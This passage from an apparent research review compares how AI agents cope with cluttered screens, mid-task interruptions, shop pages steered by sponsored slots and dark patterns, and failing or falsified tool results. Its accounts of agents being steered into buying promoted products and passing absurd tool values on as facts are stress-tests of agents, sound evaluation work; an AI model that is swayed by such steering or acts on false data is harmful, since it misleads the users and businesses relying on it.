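Yang and colleagues conclude that larger general-purpose models are broadly more robust, but that size doesn't reliably help specialist models. The most robust model they tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model, which missed on 22% of screenshots. Anthropic doesn't publish its size.

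Their explanation is over-specialization. A model trained heavily on interfaces may learn to rely on local cues, such as an icon's shape or what is next to it, and a distracting icon can supply the same cues. A larger model would then learn these shortcuts more thoroughly. This is a conjecture, because they didn't test which cues the models use.

The contrast between general-purpose and specialist models depends on which sizes we compare. From 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, both specialist families that have data at those sizes improved, and GUI-Owl-1.5 improved more than Qwen3-VL. The contrast appears only in the step to 32 billion, where Qwen3-VL's miss rate fell by seven points while the four specialist families barely changed on average. OpenCUA got six points worse, and the changes in the other three were small enough to be due to chance. With random icons, however, which are closer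 to ordinary clutter, GUI-Owl and EvoCUA improved at 32 billion (from 23.4% to 14.2% and from 17.3% to 13.8%). Specialists therefore benefit from size too, but less consistently, and the conclusion about general-purpose models comes from one family, Qwen3-VL.

Specialization also has mixed effects on how easily a model is distracted. At 8 billion parameters, GUI-Owl-1.5 and UI-Venus-1.5 did at least as well as the Qwen3-VL model of the same size, and only EvoCUA did worse. At 32 billion, both specialists did worse than Qwen3-VL. When the study was done, one of them, EvoCUA-32B, led all open-source agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of complete computer tasks, but it missed about 1.5 times as often as Qwen3-VL-32B. So a model that does well on long tasks may still click inaccurately on a cluttered screen.

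The older specialists have no usable general-purpose model to compare with, because the obvious choice, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, clicked correctly on only 11% of the unmodified screenshots. That left about 100 to test. In *GUI-Perturbed*, the same model found 87% of directly named elements. The screenshots differ, but such a large gap suggests a problem with the prompt or with how the scaffold read the model's coordinates.

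The model families also used different prompts, and only some wrote out reasoning before clicking. Qwen3-VL, GUI-Owl and EvoCUA did, while UI-TARS-1.5, UI-Venus-1.5 and Claude did not. These settings stayed the same within each family, so comparisons between sizes in a family are more reliable than comparisons between specialists and general-purpose models.

Some of the apparent gain from size could also come from larger models being more consistent across the 15 attempts, rather than more resistant to clutter. A model that misclicks at random 1% of the time, whatever is on the screen, will miss at least once in 15 independent attempts 14% of the time. GUI-Owl-7B's answers do seem to vary, since its accuracy on the unmodified screenshots ranged from 95.6% to 100% across experiments. When random icons were added, the models almost never clicked on one, even when they missed the target. Running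 each model 15 times on the unmodified screenshots would separate consistency from resistance to clutter.

### Interruptions in the middle of a task

Testing whether an agent recovers from something unexpected requires a task with more than one step. In *D-GARA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 152 tasks in eight Android apps and interrupted them partway through with a low-battery warning, a lost connection, a permission request, an update prompt or a crash. An interruption could change what the agent had to do next. For example, a navigation app closed if the agent refused it permission to use the phone's location. The agent passed if it reached the right final screen, whatever steps it took.

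The last column of the table shows the share of tasks solved without an interruption that the model also solved with one.

| Model | Clean to interrupted score | Relative degradation | Clean successes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3 to 68.4 | 14.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 to 60.5 | 12.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1 to 46.1 | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7 to 39.5 | 22.1% | 48.1% |
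| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9 to 27.0 | 54.9% | 39.6% |

The interruptions lowered scores by 17.5 points on average. Chen and colleagues judge robustness by the last column, where the two models specialized for interfaces, UI-TARS and AgentCPM-GUI, rank last. They suggest that interface training teaches a model to perceive a screen, while planning still depends on the underlying general model.

But the last column selects tasks by a single run without interruptions, which exaggerates the losses of models whose results vary from run to run. With interruptions, UI-TARS solved only 37 of the 77 tasks it had solved without them, but it also solved 23 that it had failed without them. GPT-4o solved 22 such tasks. Both models probably solved these additional tasks mostly by chance. Relative degradation largely avoids this problem. By that measure, UI-TARS did better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and only AgentCPM-GUI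 was clearly worse than the general-purpose models.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialization or size. UI-TARS has about ten times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which might explain why it lost less. Chen and colleagues credit the good results of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o to their larger size, but Google and OpenAI don't publish those sizes. AgentCPM-GUI is close in size to Qwen2.5-VL-7B but started from a different general model. All five models are at least a year old.

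A further test gives better evidence about why agents fail. Many interruptions are easy to dismiss, such as a pop-up with a "Close" button next to "Install Now". With both buttons available, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 96% of the tasks it had completed without interruptions, and AgentCPM-GUI completed 82%. When the pop-up offered only the button that led away from the task, these figures fell to 41% and 9%. Both models could usually find and press a button on a pop-up, but they often failed to return to the task after being led away from it.

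GPT-4o had a different problem in one case the researchers traced. An app crashed after the agent typed a search term. The agent reopened the app and returned to the search page, but pressed the search button without retyping the term. Its record of earlier actions included typing the term, so it acted as if the term were still there, although the search bar now held a suggestion from the app. Better grounding wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent found the right button.

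### What changes when the agent can read the page's code?

Chen and colleagues also tested two of the models in a second setup. In the main test, the model chose an action based on the screenshot, and the scaffold got the click position from an XML file describing the phone's screen. In the second setup, the model had to give the click position itself.

| Model | Positions from XML | Loss | Screenshot only | Loss |
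|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3 to 68.4 | 14.8% | 45.3 to 41.3 | 8.8% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9 to 27.0 | 54.9% | 56.6 to 19.7 | 65.1% |

This is the most controlled comparison of input formats in these studies, because the model and the tasks stay the same. Without the XML file, Gemini's clean score fell by 35 points, about three times the drop caused by interruptions. AgentCPM-GUI lost only three points, as one would expect of a model trained to find things on a phone screen. With screenshots alone, AgentCPM-GUI therefore did better than Gemini when there were no interruptions, but it completed less than half as many tasks as Gemini when there were.

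The XML file did not consistently make the agents more robust. Gemini lost a larger share of its successes with the file than without it, while AgentCPM-GUI lost a smaller share. Gemini's result may be due to the tasks it could still solve without the file, which were probably short and simple.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven complete agents on 207 web and mobile tasks with 42 kinds of disturbance, such as pop-ups, larger fonts, delayed loading and misleading labels. Six of the agents ran on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's computer-use agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The study is therefore weak evidence about which model is more robust, but it is useful for checking how much the scaffold matters when the model stays the same.

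Disturbances reduced every agent's success rate, by 13.8% to 78.6% in relative terms. The clearest contrast is between two phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent. Both used GPT-5.5 and solved 40.0% of the clean tasks, but with disturbances Mobile-Agent-E solved 25.7% and AppAgent 8.6%. The gap is only six of the 35 mobile tasks, but a difference in the underlying model can't explain it.

These figures probably understate the damage. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three runs. By that measure, an agent that succeeds half the time will solve 87.5% of tasks. If a disturbance halves its chance of success to 25%, it will still solve 58%, which looks like a loss of a third instead of a half. On the other hand, agents had only ten steps per run, so some may have been recovering when they ran out.

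Changes to how the page looked reduced success by 16.0%, less than changes in how it responded to actions (23.1%), misleading or contradictory content (26.7%), or delays and interruptions (35.3%). A test that only restyles a page will therefore miss the disturbances that reduce success most.

Agents that read the page's code did not always cope better with visual changes than agents that clicked on coordinates. Browser-Use, which reads the code as well as the screenshot, and AppAgent, which gets a list of elements from the phone, both lost more performance than the three coordinate-based agents. One possible reason is that the researchers created the web disturbances by editing the page's code, so an extra pop-up would appear in the list of elements as well as on the screen. OpenManus, which received no screenshots, had the smallest overall loss.

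Wu and colleagues call these associations exploratory because the agents also differ in their prompts, their memory and how they carry out actions. Anthropic's agent is one of the three that click on coordinates, and it uses a different model, which may explain part of that group's advantage.

Changes to the scaffold can also make an agent less brittle without a larger model. *AgentHijack* (2026) tested computer-using agents under nine common disturbances and found that they located elements poorly, were easily distracted by unexpected events and often failed to notice errors in the environment. Performance improved when the researchers added a component that was better at locating elements and an "onlooker" that summarized what the agent had done and checked the state of the environment. The onlooker addresses the kind of mistake that GPT-4o made after the crash.

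### Size, training or input?

Of the three, training explains the largest differences in how well models handle a changed screen. In the icon test, making Qwen3-VL sixteen times larger reduced its miss rate by 13 points. UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-7B are the same size and started from the same general model, but their miss rates differ by 18 points. Some of that gap may come from their prompts or from OpenCUA's written reasoning. OS-Atlas and UGround also have the same size and starting model, but OS-Atlas lost more than twice as large a share of its successes when the images got smaller.

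Some models trained specifically to use interfaces cope with cluttered screens as well as general-purpose models of the same size, while others do much worse. The training examples and rewards may matter more than whether the training focused on interfaces, but the developers changed too many things at once to tell.

How an agent observes the screen mainly affects how many tasks it can complete under normal conditions. Access to the page's code nearly doubled Gemini's score without interruptions but didn't reduce the share of successes it lost when interruptions were added. Results from the two phone agents running on GPT-5.5 suggest that the rest of the scaffold may matter more for robustness.

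Size seems to help, especially among small models, but the controlled evidence covers only single clicks by models of up to 32 billion parameters. To find out whether size also helps an agent recover from interruptions, researchers would have to run a small and a large model from the same family through a test like *D-GARA*, before and after interface training. They would have to use the same scaffold throughout and repeat each task several times.

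## Do stronger models resist a shop page arranged to steer them?

The altered screens in those tests made the right button harder to find or press. An online shop can change what an agent buys even when every button works, by choosing which products come first and when the full price appears. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested how well models resist this steering, comparing reasoning effort, size and generation under a single scaffold.

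The researchers built nine mock marketplaces, each modeled on a real platform. In each task, a user asks for a product and states requirements, such as a price under $1,000, and preferences, such as the lowest weight and the longest battery life. Exactly one product in the catalog meets every requirement and is best on every preference, so the agent never has to give up battery life for lower weight. The agent searches, compares and checks out on its own, and it succeeds only if it orders that product.

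Every task comes in two versions. In the clean version, the order of the search results has nothing to do with which product is best. In the steered version, the shop promotes a random set of other products with sponsored slots, high rankings, discount labels, badges and low-stock warnings. It also preselects extras, shows some costs late and makes some choices take more steps. None of the information is false. The low-stock warnings match the stock, and the agent can see the full price before it pays.

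The two versions differ only in presentation. The changes in this shop steer the agent toward wrong answers, whereas the accidental faults in other tests, such as timeouts, interrupt the agent without favoring any answer.

### How much five models lost

Across five models from different developers, steering cut the share of runs that ended with the best product from 78.6% to 17.3%. The shop promoted six products in each task, and agents bought one of them in 1.3% of runs without steering and 62.8% of runs with it. Most failures under steering were therefore purchases of promoted products rather than random mistakes.

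Li and colleagues also graded each purchase from 0 to 1. A product that breaks a requirement gets 0, and any other product scores higher the closer it comes to the best available on each preference. The table shows the average grades and the relative degradation.

| Model | Clean grade | Steered grade | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.970 | 0.341 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, low effort | 0.928 | 0.599 | 35% |
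| Grok-4.3, low effort | 0.914 | 0.154 | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.734 | 0.114 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 0.632 | 0.107 | 83% |

Skill at the clean task does not explain these losses. Grok shopped almost as well as Sol in the clean version but lost more than twice as large a share of its grade. Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek had very different grades in the clean version but lost nearly equal shares of them, as the constant-share hypothesis predicts.

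General capability doesn't explain the order either. Kimi-K2.6 lost less than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although it scores seven points lower on the capability index Xu and colleagues used. Reasoning may account for some of the difference, since Kimi ran with its thinking mode on and DeepSeek at low effort. But Qwen also had thinking on and lost as much as DeepSeek.

### Effort, size and generation

Li and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with one another on the 20 tasks in their general-retail shop, running each task three times. The table shows what the agents bought with steering on. "Neither" covers other products and runs without a purchase.

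| Model and effort | Best product | Promoted product | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | floor | 90.0% | about 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | floor | 70.0% | about 30% |
| GPT-5, low | 0.0% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5, low | 11.7% | 80.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 50.0% | 46.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 48.3% | 48.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, low | 0.0% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, low | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |
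| GPT-5.6-Sol, low | 51.7% | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, high | 90.0% | 8.3% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that robustness improves with capability. But these scores come from perturbed runs, and they would also rise if a model were simply a better shopper. The only clean score they report from this shop for the models in the table is for Sol at low effort, which bought the best product in all 60 clean runs.

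That one score is enough to show that more reasoning made Sol much less brittle in this shop. At low effort, Sol lost 48% of its successes to steering. At high effort, it lost at most 10%, because its clean score can't have been above 100%. The gap between the two steered scores is nearly three standard errors, even if we count the three runs of each task as one.

The result for GPT-5.5 probably has the same explanation. In almost all of its runs, it bought either the best product or a promoted one. Medium effort shifted many purchases from the promoted products to the best one, and high effort brought no further gain.

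The comparison by size is weaker. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, never bought the best product, but it rarely bought a promoted one either, and its average grade was only 0.011. Li and colleagues say it failed for reasons unrelated to steering, so its result isn't evidence that small models are easier to steer. That leaves only Terra and Sol to compare. The three sizes of GPT-5 don't help, because all of them scored zero.

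### Could the older models have found the best product?

GPT-4o and GPT-5 bought promoted products in about nine runs out of ten. An agent picking at random among the roughly 70 products would do so about one time in twelve, so the arrangement of the page influenced them. But they might not have found the best product in the clean shop either. For example, an agent that always takes the first acceptable product would buy a promoted one when the shop promotes it, and some other wrong product when the shop doesn't. Steering would change what this agent buys without reducing its success rate.

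Evidence from simpler shops is mixed. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) showed models a single page of eight products with one right answer. GPT-4.1 almost never broke an instruction about budget, color or brand. But when the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, GPT-4o failed to choose that product 72% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. The instruction didn't tell them to look for the highest rating. Finding the best of 70 products on several criteria is harder, so GPT-4o may have rarely succeeded at that task even without steering, leaving few successes for steering to undo.

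A second study, *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), does report clean scores. It tested agents on short web tasks with and without *dark patterns*, designs that trick people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for premium shipping. Without dark patterns, GPT-4o completed 99.4% of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 100%. With them, the models completed 19.6% and 26.2%, so GPT-4o lost 80% of its successes and GPT-5 lost 74%. That is a small improvement between generations, and both models did far worse than human volunteers, who completed 81% of the tasks with dark patterns.

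The rise from zero for GPT-5 to 51.7% for Sol may reflect both better shopping and better resistance to steering. Sixty clean runs of GPT-5 would show how much each contributes.

Even then, scores at the bottom of the scale could hide progress among the older models. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) dealt with the same problem at the top of the scale. The researchers offered models two equivalent products, one with a sales line such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." When the prices were equal, six kinds of added wording each won at least 95% of choices, so they looked equally powerful. The researchers then raised the price of the favored product until the model chose it only half the time. The premium needed ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Measured this way, GPT-4o and GPT-5 might differ in how strongly a promotion affects them. The paper doesn't rank models by a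 single score, because different cues swayed different models and the models responded differently to price.

### Evidence that capability makes steering worse

Cuvin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues. In the Qwen-2.5-VL family, the share of runs in which a dark pattern worked rose from 38.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 73.7% for the 72-billion-parameter model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 37.6% to 71.2% as the reasoning limit increased from 256 to 16,384 tokens. Reasoning effort made no difference for OpenAI's o3.

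Part of the increase may come from weak agents failing before the trick can work. An agent that gets lost before checkout never orders the premium shipping. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, and in about half of its runs it neither succeeded nor was manipulated. The largest completed 38.6%. Between those sizes, successes grew 3.3-fold, but manipulated runs grew only 1.9-fold. As with Luna's low rate of promoted purchases, a model can avoid manipulation because it is unable to shop.

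Gemini's result is harder to explain away because, with more reasoning, its manipulated runs grew 1.9-fold while its successes grew 1.6-fold. In one task, the user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular one before it was gone. With little reasoning, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With much more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later treated the message as a clue that the product was good, and bought it. Wang, Chen and colleagues saw reasoning models make the same kind of mistake with bad tool results.

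The two studies may disagree because their shop pages steer agents in different ways. Dark patterns in *DECEPTICON* can include fabricated claims, and thinking longer about a fabricated claim doesn't reveal the truth. In *CAVEAT*, every fact is accurate and available, so an agent that keeps looking can find the answer. The effects of individual tricks fit this explanation. Signs of popularity worked on GPT-5 in 89% of the *DECEPTICON* tasks that used them. With truthful popularity and low-stock cues in *CAVEAT*, Sol at low effort had one fewer success out of 60, which could be chance. But Sol is also a newer model, and nobody has tested it on the *DECEPTICON* pages.

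### When the catalog has 2,112 products

Sol's good result at high effort did not hold in a larger shop. Li and colleagues created five tasks in which the search results fill 88 pages, and ran Sol at high effort ten times on the clean and steered versions of each task. Sol bought the best product in 90.0% of the clean runs and in none of the 50 steered runs.

In both the clean and steered versions, the best product was not on the first page of the default results. To find it in the clean version, Sol must have turned pages, filtered or sorted the results. With steering on, Sol had the same tools and no run hit the 250-step limit, yet every run ended with a purchase from the first page. Sol could search a large catalog but stopped doing so when the shop rearranged the results.

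The larger shop had stronger steering as well as a bigger catalog. Promoted products filled its whole first page, while the small shop promoted six of about 70 products. Five tasks are also a small sample, and Li and colleagues report results on them only for Sol at high effort. Still, they show that a model can be robust in one shop and fail completely in another that uses the same methods of steering.

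### Three weaknesses in how agents choose

To find out what went wrong, Li and colleagues reviewed 200 runs and then tested three suspected weaknesses separately.

An agent shows premature search closure when it stops looking after it has seen a few acceptable products. In the small shop, one inferior product was moved from its usual place to a sponsored slot, and nothing else was changed. The number of runs in which an agent opened the product's page rose from 45 to all 60, and purchases rose from none to 48. Being seen more often can't explain the purchases, because agents had opened the page in 45 runs with the product in its usual place and never bought it.

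An agent that stops early could produce the experiment's results, but so could one that treats a sponsored slot as a recommendation. The runs that never left the first of 88 pages are clearer evidence of early stopping.

Position affects which product a model picks even when nothing on the page looks like advertising. The choices that Allouah and colleagues recorded imply that, given two otherwise identical products in the same column, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the upper one 3.4 times as often as the lower one, GPT-4.1 2.8 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.4 times. A newer version doesn't necessarily have a smaller bias. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

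Agents also show objective drift, meaning they add priorities the user never stated. In the large catalog, Li and colleagues gave Sol two equally important preferences, A and B, such as low weight and long battery life, and varied only which came first in the request. Of the products it had inspected, Sol bought the one best on A in 45 of 50 runs when A came first, and the one best on B in 41 of 50 when B came first.

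Sol's reading of the request is plausible, since people often mention what matters most to them first. But Sol faced a trade-off only because it stopped searching before it found the best product, which was both the lightest acceptable laptop and the one with the longest battery life. Early stopping may therefore partly explain objective drift, at least in these tasks.

The agents' remaining weakness is that they commit to a purchase before settling the facts. Li and colleagues found 23 runs in which an agent saw the best product but rejected it because it misread, forgot or misjudged something, most often by confusing the list price with the price it would pay. To test this, they switched on only *drip pricing*, in which the search results showed the price of a basic version and the product's own page showed the price of the version the user wanted. At low effort, Terra made the wrong purchase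 in 35 of 60 runs, each time choosing the product with the delayed price.

With drip pricing alone, Sol at low effort failed in only 10 of 60 runs. If the set-up was the same for both models, this is the best comparison of model sizes in *CAVEAT*, because neither model scored at the floor and all of Terra's wrong purchases involved the delayed price. Sol, the larger model, was much better at checking what it would pay. This did not help in the large catalog, because Sol never reached the best product.

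## Do stronger models cope better with faulty tools?

Every tool in those shops worked, but tools in real systems also time out, disappear and return false data. Studies of such failures seem to conflict. In the Princeton tests, eight of fifteen models did no worse when researchers made one tool call in five fail. But in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from completing 77% of tasks to 6% when one tool kept returning absurd values. In *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 fell from 52% to 11% when the researchers blocked most of the routes to an answer.

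Differences in what each fault requires of the agent explain much of the disagreement. After a timeout, the agent only has to repeat the call. If a tool is permanently unavailable, the agent has to find another way to do the task. If a tool returns a false result, the agent first has to notice that something is wrong. The tests also differ in how many of their tasks contain a fault.

### How often does a fault get in the way?

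Few tool faults in the Princeton tests persisted after automatic retries. If a typical task took about ten tool calls, the scores imply that agents recovered from roughly 85% of the faults that did persist.

Zhu and colleagues put the fault on a tool that the task depends on, so it affects nearly every run, and an agent that never recovers scores close to zero. When the fault was a single error message and the prompt mentioned that tools can fail, their nine models recovered 81% of the time on average. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) reports 38 recoveries from 47 faults, also 81%, for agents that simply alternate between reasoning and acting. The three studies give similar recovery rates for visible errors. The Princeton scores are close to the maximum mainly because few runs contained a fault that mattered.

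Gupta's study can't show whether stronger models cope better. It compares only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, on 20 tasks. Gupta defined four fault levels but tested only two, no faults and faults in about one call in six. Adding the faults lowered success by about 7.5 points for the simple agent and 10 points for one that also reflects on its failures, though these runs also reworded many of the requests. Gupta doesn't report the drops for each model, so it is unclear whether faults changed the ranking. The two models' overall scores were within a point of each other.

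Gupta also tested some types of fault separately, with 80 runs each. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with cut-off responses and 75 with rate limits, which reject calls that come too quickly. After a rate limit, an agent has to wait and try again, and some agents gave up instead. The difference of four runs between timeouts and rate limits could be chance. The mixture of faults in the main runs included stale data and *schema drift*, a change in the format of a tool's output, but Gupta never tested either alone.

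### One tool, several ways to fail

Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools. For example, an investor might ask for Apple's share price in euros as part of a longer request. The researchers ran each task with working tools and then in four faulty versions. The price tool might return an error once, an error every time, an absurd value (such as a negative price) once, or an absurd value every time. Every model was tested on the same tasks with the same faults.

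In this design, repeating the call fixes any one-time fault, whether an error message or a negative price, so comparing the two shows how much harder it is to notice a false result than an error message. Comparing a one-time error with a persistent one shows how much harder it is to find another route than to repeat the call.

The table gives the clean score and the relative degradation for eight of the nine models. The last column is for runs where the prompt also warned that tools may fail or return unexpected data.

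| Model | Clean score | Error once | Error every time | Absurd value once | Absurd value once, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 36% | 65% | 93% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 21% | 57% | 89% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 16% | 58% | 91% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 3% | 50% | 83% | 63% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 35% | 60% | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.3% | none | 63% | 89% | 75% |
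| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | none | 55% | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5% | 2% | 60% | 85% | 80% |

A model's clean score is a poor guide to how well it handles a single error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best clean score and lost the largest share of it, while the three Qwen models lost almost nothing. GPT-5.5, the ninth model, scored 70% with working tools and lost 4%. Claude's loss shrank from 36% to 1% when the prompt included the warning, so the model was able to repeat a failed call but often didn't unless it had a reason to expect failures.

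Every model in the table lost at least half of its successes when errors persisted. Part of that loss comes from tasks that no agent could complete. A quarter of the tasks have only one route, and if a tool on that route is gone, Zhu and colleagues count a run as successful only if the agent stops and reports the problem. With the ordinary prompt, which requires the agent to complete every part of the request and doesn't mention stopping, models stopped correctly on only 1% to 9% of these tasks.

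Tasks that the agent can still complete another way are a fairer test. When a single tool could replace the missing one, seven of the models together lost 15% of their successes. When the agent needed a different sequence of tools, they lost 61%. In the second case, losses ranged from 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 73% for Qwen3.6-27B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 71% despite its high clean score, so a high clean score didn't reliably prevent losses here either.

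### When only a long detour remains

Liu and colleagues ran a larger test of how agents search for another route, with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the full list of tools, so it describes the information it has or needs, and a search function returns matching tools. Every task takes at least five tool calls.

With all the tools available, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 63%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each solved 52%. Llama-3.3-70B solved 19%. The other five models, which included GPT-5.4 mini and three small Qwen models, solved about 3% or less, so their scores could hardly drop any further.

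The researchers then blocked tools for four of the models: GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B. Whenever a search would have returned a blocked tool, it returned three stand-ins instead. For example, if the blocked tool looked up a refund's status, one stand-in returned an error, another returned a nonsense status such as "tuna", and the third looked up the order's status instead. At least one working route always remained.

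| Routes left open | GPT-5.4's score | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51.9% | |
| One | about 30% | about 42% |
| Only the longest | 11.4% | 78% |

All four models did worse as Liu and colleagues blocked more routes. They say that leaving only the longest route hurt stronger models most, but they measure this in percentage points, and a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose. They also didn't block tools for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on the clean tasks. GPT-5.4's result therefore shows that a fairly capable model can lose most of its successes, but not that it is more brittle than a weaker one.

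Some of the fall from 30% to 11% is probably due to the length of the longest route rather than trouble recovering from faults. That route takes more calls, and the models did worse on longer tasks even when every tool worked. To measure recovery alone, researchers could remove the shorter routes without adding faulty stand-ins and see how often an agent completes the long one.

In failed runs with blocking, the agent had usually (in 71% of cases) already found a tool that would have helped before it made an unproductive call, so a lack of suitable tools wasn't the main problem. When an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, but most models gained less than five points.

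The models also failed in different ways. When runs with blocking failed, GPT-5.4 usually reported that it couldn't find the answer (81%), although the prompt stated that every task was solvable. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching without making progress (85%). DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B mostly gave a wrong value (66% and 72%). Each model's most common type of failure was the same when every tool worked. For a company that uses the agent, a wrong account number is much more harmful than a report that no answer was found, but the success rate counts them equally.

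GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newer model, shows a similar tendency in Zhu and colleagues' test. With the warning in the prompt, it responded correctly to 86% of permanent errors on tasks with a single route, where it should stop. It recovered from only 5% on tasks where a different sequence of tools would have worked. The warning seems to have helped it determine when to stop, but not when to try another route.

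### Noticing that a result is false

In Liu and colleagues' test, agents never passed an error message to another tool as if it were data, but after a silent failure they used the false value in a later call 42% of the time. The rate was 76% for Llama-3.3-70B and 56% for GPT-5.4. The other two models must have had lower rates than GPT-5.4, since the overall rate is lower. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, has almost the same clean score as GPT-5.4. Overall capability may help a model reject false values, but it doesn't explain the differences between these models.

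In one run, GPT-5.4 needed the reference number of a bank account. The first tool returned an error, so GPT-5.4 tried another, which returned "aaabbbundefined". It had worked around the visible error, but it reported this string as the account reference even though a human clerk would have questioned it at once.

Zhu and colleagues found that, without the warning, a single absurd value reduced the successes of each of the eight models in the table by more than 80%. Scores fell to between 3% and 12%, and this floor effect makes it hard to tell which model was least brittle.

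The warning cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss from 91% to 37% but didn't change MiniMax-M2.7's. An agent's recovery rate is the share of faults it dealt with correctly. GPT-5.5 had the highest, at about 65%, a figure implied by the published averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 30%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 29%, and the others from 10% to 17%. Of the five models with the highest clean scores, all but GLM-5.1 were also among the top four for recovery rate. The rank correlation between clean score and recovery rate is about 0.6, which is suggestive but not statistically significant with nine models.

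The same models did better when the tool kept returning absurd values. On tasks that had another route, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 58% to 61% with the warning, while the five other models in the table lost 72% to 81%. Stronger models seem to be better at checking results, but they mostly don't check unless the prompt gives them a reason to.

The clean runs didn't include the warning, so some of the improvement could come from a better prompt rather than greater robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored higher with a single error and the warning (71%) than with working tools and no warning (68%). But an effect of that size can't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise from 7% to 43% with a single absurd value.

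A flaw in the scaffold may also have affected some models more than others. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the scaffold ran only the first but kept all of them in the conversation record, so the model could reasonably assume they had all run. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes this problem and fixes it for its own tests. In the original scores, a model that often writes several calls at once would have been at a disadvantage, with or without faults.

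Real silent faults may be harder to notice than the ones in either study. Zhu and colleagues required each false value to be detectable by common sense, without checking another source, as a negative share price would be. An agent that carefully examined every result could still miss a fault that doesn't meet this condition, such as a flight list that leaves out the earliest flight.

### Does recovery improve with size?

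Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, by total size. With each tenfold increase in size, the clean score rose by 17.9 points and the recovery rate by 4.9 points. They conclude that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly than the ability to complete ordinary tasks, and that it may need separate training.

The recovery rate rises more slowly, but its small gain of 4.9 points still suggests that larger models are slightly less brittle. The rate counts only runs in which the agent met a fault, so it wouldn't rise if larger models were no better at handling faults. It also averages visible and silent faults, and the models recovered from so few silent ones that any improvement on those would be hard to see.

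A comparison of six models from four developers also can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. Qwen3.5-397B is eleven times larger than Qwen3.5-35B and belongs to the same generation, but with the ordinary prompt their clean scores were 42.0% and 41.5%, and both recovered from about 30% of faults. If size alone produced the trend across the six models, the larger Qwen model should have had a clean score almost 19 points higher.

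### Why the worst fault differs between tests

False results did more damage than errors in both of these studies, but Wang and colleagues found the opposite on the search questions in *AgentNoiseBench*. On those questions, GLM-4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost a much larger share of their successes to failed calls than to false facts.

One explanation is that the false values affected different parts of the task. Zhu and colleagues deliberately changed values that a later tool needed, so an agent that didn't notice would almost certainly fail. A false sentence in a search result may be irrelevant to the answer, but an agent that doesn't repeat a failed search has no document to read. The damage therefore depends on both the type of fault and how much the rest of the task relies on the faulty result.

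The timing of a fault may matter for the same reason. Wang and colleagues found that noise did the most damage in the middle of a run. Liu and colleagues saw many agents go wrong at a similar stage even without blocking. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures on the clean tasks, the agent made some progress, took a step that didn't help, and never made progress again. A fault in the middle of a task could cause a similar unproductive step. Neither study tested whether stronger models recover better from a fault at that stage.

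Misleading tools can be easier to handle than false results because an agent can read a tool's description before using it. Liu and colleagues' test included tools with a similar name but a different function, which their descriptions stated accurately. These tools made up at most 3% of the stand-ins that any model used. An incorrect description would be harder to detect. Xu and colleagues included such errors in their comparison of ten models, but changes to tool descriptions were not the most harmful kind of change on either of their benchmarks.

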